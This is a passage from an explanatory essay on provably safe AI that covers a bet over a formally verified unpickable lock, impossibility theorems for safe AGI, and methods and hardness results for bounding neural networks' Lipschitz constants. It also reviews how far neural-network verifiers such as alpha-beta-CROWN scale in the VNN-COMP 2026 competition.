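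Suppose that a realistic simulator costs a billion dollars and each trial costs one dollar. The 50 per cent guarantee then costs $1,000,000,005 and the one-in-a-million guarantee about $1,003,000,000, so Dickson is right. If the simulator costs a thousand dollars, the second guarantee costs about 3,000 times as much as the first, and he is wrong. Nobody in the exchange estimated the cost of the simulator or of a trial.

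The value of a weak guarantee also depends on how people use the system. If a DNA synthesiser makes 1,000 sequences a day, a bound of 1 per cent allows ten dangerous ones. And a bound on the rate among ordinary requests doesn't apply to someone searching for the exceptions. Dickson's standard is reasonable for this case. But for a single decision with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a method that guarantees at most 5 per cent would be well worth having.

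### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* lists 14 projects that could advance the field. One is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this project "a beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach, and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. He offered the same bet against another listed project, provable bounds for all popular machine-learning methods, if the bounds had to be non-trivial.

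Omohundro declined, saying that he claimed only that such projects should happen. But a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* wanted to take the bet on the lock. Hatfield-Dodds proposed these terms, and the co-author accepted the main ones, though not without questioning the need for several copies:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if there are fewer than three matching copies of the lock.
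- Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds, and loses if there have been credible attempts and all have failed.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, each side gives half its stake to charity.
- The design must be available to the pickers in advance and must allow at least a thousand different keys.

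The co-author later put the chance of success below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. At odds of 10 to 1, the co-author breaks even if the chance of success is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Less than three months remain before the first deadline, and no verified lock seems to have appeared. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because no such lock appears, that will show that nobody gave the project priority, but little about whether such a proof is possible.

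A lock that came without a proof shows more clearly how hard it is to specify "unpickable". Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that moves the key to another place inside the mechanism before testing it. A lockpicker inserted a blank brass key and turned it gently, and the pins marked the metal. He filed down the marked places and tried again, and after more than an hour the lock opened. Hackaday notes that some people would still call such a lock unpickable.

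A specification has to settle this with numbers, such as how long the attacker has and how much force the tools can apply. It also has to define whether trying every key counts as picking, since trying a thousand keys at ten seconds each takes less than three hours. The proof needs a manufacturing tolerance as well, because a proof about a perfectly made lock doesn't cover any lock that a factory can make. Ordinary lockpicking works because pins and holes never line up perfectly, so the pins catch one at a time.

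### What worst-case theorems leave open

Some sceptics rely on general impossibility theorems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. Their definitions matter a great deal:

- A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". This is soundness.
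- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs always halt, and a program G asks A about G itself. G runs forever if A answers that G always halts, and stops at once if A gives any other answer. If A is safe, it can't answer that G always halts, because that answer would be false, so G does halt. People who trust A can use this argument to prove that G halts, but A can never give that answer. Improving A doesn't help, because one can build a new G around the improved version.

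Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that doesn't halt within T steps, and people who trust A have a short proof of this. But A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. Another version allows A to give probabilities, as long as they are within 0.25 of the truth. In that version, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but A never gives an answer about it.

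The theorems are correct, but each concerns programs built to defeat one particular system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A gatekeeper that answers "don't know" about G blocks a program that nobody needed.

Omohundro replies to arguments of this type that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs that are easy to verify. If a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of rounds, every program in it halts. A simple image classifier also halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. Among the programs people actually want, the useful figure would be the share on which a sound verifier has to abstain, but the theorems don't give it.

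Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports ongoing work to prove that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Verifying ordinary neural networks is also NP-complete. NP-completeness doesn't determine how large a case people can solve. If the worst case of size n takes 2^n steps, then n = 1,000 takes about 10^301 steps, far more than any computer could run. If it takes 2^(n/100) steps, the growth is still exponential, but n = 1,000 takes only 1,024 steps. Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst one.

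Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete, and proposes safety limits that hardware enforces whatever the software does. A fuse, for example, limits the current without any definition of harm, though somebody still has to choose its rating in amperes. An incomplete specification can likewise be useful if it covers enough of the harm that people worry about.

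### When nobody can write the specification

Sometimes an argument doesn't need numbers. A commenter under Dickson's post imagined a program that talks to other computers on the internet and must not damage any of them. One of them might be a database server with an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. The specification would have to describe all the other software and every way it can fail. A specification that forbids the program to affect anything is easy to write, but it makes the program useless. Knowing the program's Lipschitz constant wouldn't help, because there is no usable requirement to measure a margin against.

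Misinformation poses the same problem. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so whether it is misinformation depends on more than the picture. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds suggests writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes but allows the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on genetic engineering and biosecurity. A commenter under Goldhaber and Omohundro's list recalled that cryptographers took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler.

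Even a precise specification can omit an important requirement. Omohundro wants to formalize the design rules for bridges so that a computer can prove that a design follows them. He points to the world's 5 million bridges, which rarely fail. A commenter replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that he could design a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses. The proof for such a bridge would be valid, and every calculated margin would be correct. Tighter bounds on the quantities in the rules wouldn't reveal the missing rule. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, but said that a proof would at least guarantee that a design follows the rules, without anyone having to trust an expert.

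This argument rules out a guarantee only when we can't write a formal specification. We can write one for "the motor is off whenever the doors are open", but not for "the program never harms anyone else's computer".

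## How is a network's Lipschitz constant bounded, and how loose is the result?

A tighter upper bound on L gives a stronger certificate, so it can be worth a lot of computing time. Methods range from the fastest, which multiplies together one number per layer, to the slowest, which find L exactly but may take exponential time.

### Multiplying the layers

In a simple feed-forward network, each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. It then applies an activation function to each entry of the result separately. The most common activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer usually has no activation function.

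*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) derives the product bound for such networks in a few lines. When we compare two inputs x and y, the biases cancel:

(Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y).

The Lipschitz constant of this step is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the norm of W, written ‖W‖. ReLU has a constant of 1, because two numbers never move further apart when negative values become 0. If one step multiplies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together multiply them by at most 12. For a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_N, this gives

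L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.

In the Euclidean norm, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. A computer can approximate it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and then by its transpose, which is fast even for large matrices. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, used this method in AutoLip, a program that bounds the Lipschitz constant of any automatically differentiable function. The approximation approaches the norm from below, so a sound upper bound must include a small allowance for the remaining error.

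The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose that W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, while W₂ does the reverse. Without an activation in between, the two matrices leave every vector unchanged, so L = 1, but the product bound is 100. Scaman and Virmaux's second method, SeqLip, accounts for some of this misalignment by considering pairs of consecutive layers. It must solve a maximisation problem for each pair, and if its search misses the maximum, the result can be too small to be a valid bound.

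### Using the slope of the activation

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU has a constant of 1. But ReLU also never decreases. If its input rises by some amount, its output rises by between 0 and 1 times that amount. This is an example of a slope restriction, which for an activation function σ has the form

α ≤ (σ(u) − σ(v)) / (u − v) ≤ β for all u ≠ v.

ReLU and most other common activations satisfy it with α = 0 and β = 1.

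Kuang and colleagues show why this helps with a network of two neurons, f(x) = σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. Take μ = 3 and λ = 2. If the slope of σ could be anything from −1 to 1, both terms could increase f at once, and f could change at a rate of 5. If the slope is between 0 and 1, increasing x can only raise f through the first term and lower it through the second, so the rate is at most 3, when the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0. The product bound is √13 · √2, or about 5.1.

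A computer can find such arguments by itself. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the standard method, LipSDP. Here is what it does for this example. Let d be a change in x, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. Since a lies between 0 and 3d, the product a(a − 3d) is never positive, and neither is b(b − 2d). Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

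(a − b)² − 9d² = 2a(a − 3d) + 3b(b − 2d) − (a + b − 3d)² − b².

No term on the right-hand side can be positive, so |a − b| is at most 3|d|, which proves that L ≤ 3.

The hard part is finding the multipliers 2 and 3. LipSDP gives every neuron its own multiplier and looks for the values that give the smallest bound while ensuring that the remainder (here −(a + b − 3d)² − b²) is never positive. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

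The program involves a matrix with a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so the computation needed to solve it grows quickly with the size of the network. Kuang and colleagues describe LipSDP as a polynomial-time algorithm, which is correct for semidefinite programs of this kind. Xu and Sivaranjani, who are among those colleagues, overstate the growth in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), where they write that it is exponential in the number of layers. Even polynomial growth can be too fast to be practical, however. Using a single multiplier for each layer saves time but gives a looser bound.

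ECLipsE, an earlier method by Xu and Sivaranjani, splits the large problem into one small problem per layer. After each layer, it computes a matrix M that defines a weighted length, √(vᵀMv), for a change v in the layer's output. It chooses M so that the weighted length of a change never grows from one layer to the next. Converting the final weighted length back into an ordinary length gives the bound. M also contains information about which directions the earlier layers stretch, whereas the product bound passes on only one number per layer.

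ECLipsE's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its memory use doesn't grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. A variant called ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small optimisation problem with a formula, which makes it almost instantaneous, but its bounds are usually looser. EP-LipSDP turns LipSDP into a problem about eigenvalues without loosening the bound.

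### Bounds within a region

All these bounds are global, and none of them depends on the biases. To see what this costs, add a bias to the second neuron of the example:

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10).

This function has slope 0 for negative x, slope 3 between 0 and 5, and slope 1 beyond 5. Without the bias of −10, its slope never exceeds 1. LipSDP gives a bound of 3 in both cases, which is exact with the bias but three times too large without it. Even with the bias, 3 is too large if we consider only inputs between 6 and 8, where the slope is exactly 1.

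A local bound makes use of this. The Jacobian of a network at x is the matrix of the slopes of all outputs with respect to all inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that the local constant on a region such as a ball is the largest norm that the Jacobian takes there, given a suitable definition at the kinks of ReLU. For a ReLU network the Jacobian is

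J(x) = W_N · D_{N−1} · W_{N−1} · … · D₁ · W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on (its input is positive) and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Only the D matrices depend on x, so the task is to find out which neurons can be on within the region.

Bound propagation does this by pushing ranges through the network layer by layer. Xu and Sivaranjani combine it with ECLipsE, for inputs in a ball around some centre:

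1. Run the centre of the ball through the network.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, bound how fast its input can change with the network's input. Multiplied by the radius of the ball, this gives a range around the value at the centre.
3. If the whole range is positive, the neuron's slope is 1. If it is all negative, the slope is 0. Otherwise the slope may be anything between 0 and 1.
4. Use these narrower slope restrictions in the ECLipsE step for the layer, and continue with the next one.

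Step 1 uses the biases, so this method can distinguish cases that LipSDP can't. In a small enough ball, every neuron is typically either always on or always off, so the network is affine there and the bound equals the norm of the Jacobian. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, the bounds did approach that norm as the ball shrank. Their smaller test networks had five inputs and 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, so at most about 1,500 neurons.

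Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation gives little information over a large ball, where most neurons could be either on or off. The certified radius also can't exceed the radius of the region over which L is bounded. If the margin is 2 and L is at most 10 within a distance of 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.14, but only 0.1 is certified, because L might be larger further out.

The largest slope measured across many inputs is a lower bound on L, so it can't support a certificate, but it shows how loose an upper bound might be. The measured slope can also be wrong. Jordan and Dimakis write the function x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, computes a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. The two prove that this kind of error affects almost no networks.

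### Computing the constant exactly

A ReLU network has one Jacobian for each combination of on and off neurons that can occur, and its Lipschitz constant L is the largest norm of these Jacobians. The obvious way to compute L exactly is to check every combination. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the number of combinations that grows like n^(hd) for h hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this is on the order of 10^8 for 2 inputs and 10^40 for 10 inputs.

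Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, is designed to avoid most of this work. It describes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns can only be 0 or 1. Each neuron has one such unknown to show whether it is on or off, and linear constraints rule out combinations that no input in the region produces. A solver fixes some of these unknowns, bounds the best result the rest could give, and drops that branch of the search if it can't beat the best result so far. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound on L.

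LipMIP works for the maximum norm and for the norm that sums the absolute values of the entries. Jordan and Dimakis say it is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers, but they argue that it is still useful for measuring how far off the faster methods are.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so researchers don't expect to find an exact method that is fast for every network.

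The maximum-cut problem, which is NP-complete, shows why L is hard to compute. The problem is to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of friends as possible end up on opposite teams. To represent it as a network, use one neuron per person and one input per pair of friends. Each input enters one friend's neuron with weight 1 and the other's with weight −1, and the network adds up the outputs of all the neurons. The neurons that are on represent one team, and those that are off represent the other. If two friends are on the same team, their input has no effect on the output, because either the weights cancel or both neurons are off. If they are on opposite teams, the output changes with their input at a rate of 1 or −1. The length of the vector of slopes is therefore the square root of the number of separated pairs. One extra input per person, with a tiny weight, ensures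 that every combination of on and off can occur and hardly changes the lengths. L is the greatest of these lengths, so computing it would reveal how many pairs the best split separates.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that finding a network's steepest slope is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of 1. These networks are convex, so their lowest output is easy to find. The paper also shows that the problem stays hard with few inputs if we want high accuracy. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the running time must grow as a power of the network's size and of the accuracy, and the exponent must rise almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

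For most purposes a good approximation would be enough. But this is also hard in the worst case:

- With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate L within any constant factor, as Froese and colleagues report. If a polynomial-time algorithm could always get within a factor of a million, then P would equal NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.
- For the two norms that LipMIP handles, Jordan and Dimakis prove a stronger result. It relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem can't be solved in less than exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a ratio of order s^(1−c), for any constant c above 0, where s is the size of the network's description. With s = 1,000,000 and c = 0.1, s^(1−c) is about 250,000.
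- Even for a deep network with one input and one output, *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP. So getting within 4 per cent is too much to ask in general.

These theorems concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier. Jordan and Dimakis note that solvers for mixed-integer programs usually finish well within their worst-case running time.

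### Where the looseness comes from

Kuang and colleagues give a very small example of a loose bound. It has two neurons in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 1000 · 1000 = 1,000,000. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is always 0. The second neuron is dead (off for every input), so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

LipSDP does no better here. It uses only the weights and the fact that the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1. The activation σ(x) = x also satisfies this restriction, and it would make z equal to −1,000,000x. Any bound that follows from these facts alone must also hold in this case, so it must be at least 1,000,000.

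A dead neuron is an example of a more general problem. A neuron's slope contributes to L only if some input turns the neuron on, and two neurons contribute together only if some input turns both on. Kuang and colleagues argue that bounding L is hard because of the reachability problem, their name for the question of which values a hidden layer can take.

A network's Lipschitz constant depends on its biases because they determine when each neuron turns on. Kuang and colleagues consider a network with one input and a single hidden layer, where each neuron computes ReLU(x + b) with its own bias b and the output alternately adds and subtracts the results. With 100 neurons, the product bound is √100 · √100 = 100. If the biases are 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, the neurons turn on one at a time with alternating signs, so their slopes keep cancelling and the true constant is 1. If the 50 subtracted neurons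 have a bias of 1 and the 50 added neurons have a bias of −1, all the subtracted neurons turn on before any of the added ones, and the constant is 50. A method that doesn't use the biases must give the same bound for both networks. To be sound, that bound must be at least 50, which is 50 times the first network's true constant.

The product bound also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change the function the network computes. For any positive α, ReLU(αx) = α · ReLU(x), so multiplying a neuron's bias and incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. Suppose two neurons each connect their own input to their own output with weights of 1, so both weight matrices have norm 1. If we rescale one neuron, the norm of the first matrix becomes 1,000, but the other neuron keeps the norm of the second at 1, so the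 product bound rises from 1 to 1,000. Kuang and colleagues point out that any ordinary ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

This kind of looseness can be removed by having a computer search for the scale factors that minimize the product bound. LipSDP doesn't need the search if every neuron has its own multiplier, because the multipliers adjust to the scale. The version with one multiplier per layer takes less compute but is still affected by the scale.

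The bound gets looser with depth because the overestimates for each layer multiply. In a 50-layer network, overestimating each layer by 10 per cent makes the bound too large by a factor of about 117, and overestimating each by a factor of 2 makes it too large by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15.

The networks in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* contain a building block that shows this well. It is the tent function,

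t(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 · ReLU(2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its slope is never steeper than 2. If we feed the output of one tent into the next, 50 times over, the true constant is 2^50, so some of the exponential growth is real. But the bounds grow much faster:

| Method | Constant for one tent | Overestimate after 50 tents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | none |
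| LipSDP | 4 | a factor of about 10^15 |
| Product bound with the best rescaling | 6 | a factor of about 7 × 10^23 |
| Product bound | 6.3 | a factor of about 10^25 |

LipSDP's bound of 4 is the slope a tent would have if only its second neuron were on. This never happens, because the first neuron is already on when the second turns on at x = ½. It could happen with other biases, and the bound has to cover that case.

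Bound propagation helps only a little here. If x is between 0 and 1, it shows that the first neuron is never off and correctly bounds the slope of the first tent by 2. But interval arithmetic puts that tent's output between −2 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, so it cannot rule out the wrong combination for the second tent. Splitting the input range into smaller intervals fixes this, but the graph of 50 tents has 2^50 straight segments.

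### How loose are the bounds in practice?

According to Kuang and colleagues, the product bound was loose by a factor of between 10^2 and more than 10^20 in published experiments. A factor of 10^20 would reduce a certified radius of 0.14 to about 10^−21, which is too small to be useful.

The bounds are much tighter for shallow networks. Kuang and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and bounded its Lipschitz constant in three ways. The last column gives the certified radius for a margin of 2.

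| Method | Bound on L | Time | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not given | 0.053 |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds | 0.064 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds | 0.079 |

They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. They conclude that more than half of ECLipsE's advantage comes from finding good scale factors, which a simple search can do in about a tenth of the time. This is true of the difference between the bounds, where rescaling accounts for 4.84 of the total reduction of 8.90. But the radius depends on the ratio of the bounds, and by that measure rescaling accounts for slightly less than half of the advantage. Either way, the slowest of the three methods increases the radius by only 50 per cent.

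These figures don't show how far the bounds are from the true constant. In another experiment on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues found that the product bound of an ordinary ReLU network was 12.6 times the steepest change a computer search could find. The true constant lies between the two, so the bound is at most 12.6 times too large. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* reports that LipSDP's bounds, which are computed by semidefinite programming, almost coincide with the true constant for networks trained on MNIST. That may well be right for those networks, but the examples with the dead neuron and the tents show that it can't be right for all networks.

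Kuang and colleagues also planted a dead neuron in an MNIST network before training it. The neuron had a steep slope, but no input could activate it. After ordinary training, the product bound was about 30,000. ECLipsE's bound was much lower, but still 345 times the steepest change they could find.

They draw the stronger conclusion from their theory that every network is hard to verify. They prove that we can add two neurons to any ReLU network with more than three hidden layers so that a tiny change in the biases determines whether the neurons do nothing or make L arbitrarily large. They then argue that no polynomial-time verifier can tell which, assuming P ≠ NP.

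A fast method can still give the right answer for a particular network. For the two neurons with weights of 1000 and −1000, plain interval arithmetic is enough. It gives y ≥ 0, so −1000y ≤ 0 and therefore z = 0.

Finding the steepest combination of on and off neurons can be NP-hard even when every combination can occur, as in the network built from pairs of friends. But Kuang and colleagues are right that a method that doesn't use the biases can't distinguish a harmless network from a very steep one. They acknowledge that they haven't extensively checked their conclusions against published results that suggest otherwise.

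## How large a network can be verified directly?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast an output can change, but most specifications limit only its value. For example, a score that has to stay below 6 might swing between 4 and 5 a thousand times as the input crosses some region. Its Lipschitz constant would be huge, but it would still meet the specification. Direct verification doesn't need the constant. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It may find one, prove that none exists, or stop without a result. The drawback is that each result covers only that region and condition.

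### Why fifty neurons can be too many

Every ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once we fix the state of each neuron, the network is a linear formula, and we can look for a counterexample by solving a set of linear inequalities, which computers do quickly even with thousands of unknowns. But a region often contains some inputs that turn a neuron on and others that turn it off, and each such neuron doubles the number of cases. Ten of these neurons give 1,024 cases, and fifty give about 10^15, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases a second.

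Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has many yes-or-no variables and many conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and we want values that meet all the conditions. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The neuron

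ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The first output adds up such neurons, one for each condition, so it is 0 only if every condition holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 would be cheating, so the second output adds up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the variables, which is 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. Now ask a verifier to prove that the two outputs are never both 0. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method like that. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard too, so the narrower question doesn't avoid the worst case.

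### Bound first, then split

Practical verifiers try to determine the sign of most neurons with little computation, and split into cases only when necessary. The fastest method is interval propagation, which applies interval arithmetic layer by layer and takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times. For a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −3 to 2, which leaves the sign undetermined.

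Like all interval arithmetic, it ignores how quantities depend on each other. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x between −1 and 1. The true output is always 0. Interval propagation puts each ReLU between 0 and 1, and their difference between −1 and 1. If a verifier keeps track of the fact that both terms are the same quantity z, it computes z − z = 0 and the error disappears.

In a deep network, such errors compound from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced tighter bounds with intervals for some of the inner neurons of digit classifiers. This shifted the output bounds by up to about 6 in the four-layer network. In the six-layer network the shift was almost 800, far larger than the margin in our example.

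Linear bound propagation, the approach of a family of methods called CROWN, keeps more information. It encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer by these lines, until it has a lower and an upper bound on the output that are linear functions of the original input. Terms that depend on the same input can cancel along the way.

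In the example, if one neuron supplies both terms, its weights of 1 and −1 add up to 0 and the bound is exact. If the network has two separate neurons that happen to compute the same thing, CROWN doesn't notice that they are equal. It bounds the output from above by

(x + 1)/2 − λx.

With λ = 0 this can be as large as 1, no better than intervals. With λ = ½ it is ½ everywhere, and the lower bound is −½ by the same argument, so the range is half as wide. A refinement called α-CROWN improves λ in small steps, as in network training. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

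Branch and bound removes the remaining error. Here, the verifier splits the range of x at 0. In the upper half both neurons are on, so the output is x − x = 0, and in the lower half both are off, so it is 0 − 0 = 0. This proves that the output is always 0. In general, wherever the bound is too loose, the verifier picks an undecided neuron (or cuts the range of one input in half) and treats the two cases separately, repeating this as often as needed.

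The verifier saves work by closing branches early. With 50 undecided neurons, a proof that succeeds after three splits covers 2^47 cases, or about 10^14. In the worst case, no branch closes early and the verifier must check all 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete. Adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines all of this. When it splits on a neuron, it adds the condition "this neuron is on" to the linear bounds using an adjustable multiplier. It therefore doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every branch, and a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of branches at once.

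### The collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and his co-authors applied their verifier to 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. These networks were an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One advisory is "clear of conflict", and the other four tell the aircraft to turn.

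Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extends a classic method for linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU conditions, repairs them one by one, and splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that the search could often ignore many of the neurons. They proved, for example, that the networks always give "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never give it if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

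These networks became a standard test with 186 questions about their properties. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN answered many of them in about two seconds. The tools proved the desired property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A new set of 50 questions tests whether outputs of these networks are monotonic, meaning that they move in only one direction as an input increases. The tools found a counterexample for every one.

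Each of the 139 proofs covers a single advisory at a single moment, so none shows that two aircraft will miss each other. Proving that would also require a world model that covers how both aircraft move after the advisory, which advisory comes next, and how far off the sensors can be. The networks were also an early prototype, and the proofs don't automatically apply to a later version with different weights.

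### VGG16

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Stanley Bak, one of the organisers, proposed it to find out how far verifiers could scale. Each of the 18 questions about VGG16 is whether its label for one photograph stays the same under a set of small changes. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved that it does for all 18, and three other tools proved this for 15 or 16.

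davidad has cited the VGG16 proofs as evidence that verification needs access to a network's weights but no understanding of how the network might fail. He is right about that, and it is a real advantage over interpretability research. He has also written that he doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well.

The VGG16 results are less impressive than the size of the network suggests. Some of the questions allow every pixel to change, but others allow only one. Each neuron in VGG16's first layer depends on a 3 by 3 window of pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's roughly 3.2 million neurons. The rest keep the values they had on the original photograph, so the verifier can treat them as constants. The effect spreads in later layers, but only from those few neurons. Ladner and colleagues say how many pixels may change but not by how much, and without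 that figure it is unclear whether the proofs are worth a lot or almost nothing. Either way, the proofs cover only 18 regions, each around a different photograph.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Researchers have held the VNN-COMP competition every year since 2020, and α,β-CROWN has won it every year since 2021. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits for a set of questions normally add up to at most six hours, and every tool runs on rented computers of equal cost. The GPU most teams chose has 24 gigabytes of memory, far less than a laboratory would use to train a large model.

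α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track of 2026, or 94 per cent. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled | Of which proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 139 |
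| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Power-flow predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 min on average | 68 of 69 | 62 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 min | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min on average | 32 of 32 | 20 |
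| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 18 |

A tool can settle a high share of questions while providing few or no guarantees. For the traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any specification, although α,β-CROWN settled 80 per cent of the questions.

The shares also depend on how the designers chose the questions. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a similar method could easily verify and those for which an attack had found a counterexample, leaving only difficult cases. The success rate on ordinary images would be higher. One of the proposers tested this more directly with six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. He gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about ordinary test images. Overall, 5 per cent remained unresolved, and 14 per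 cent did for the worst network.

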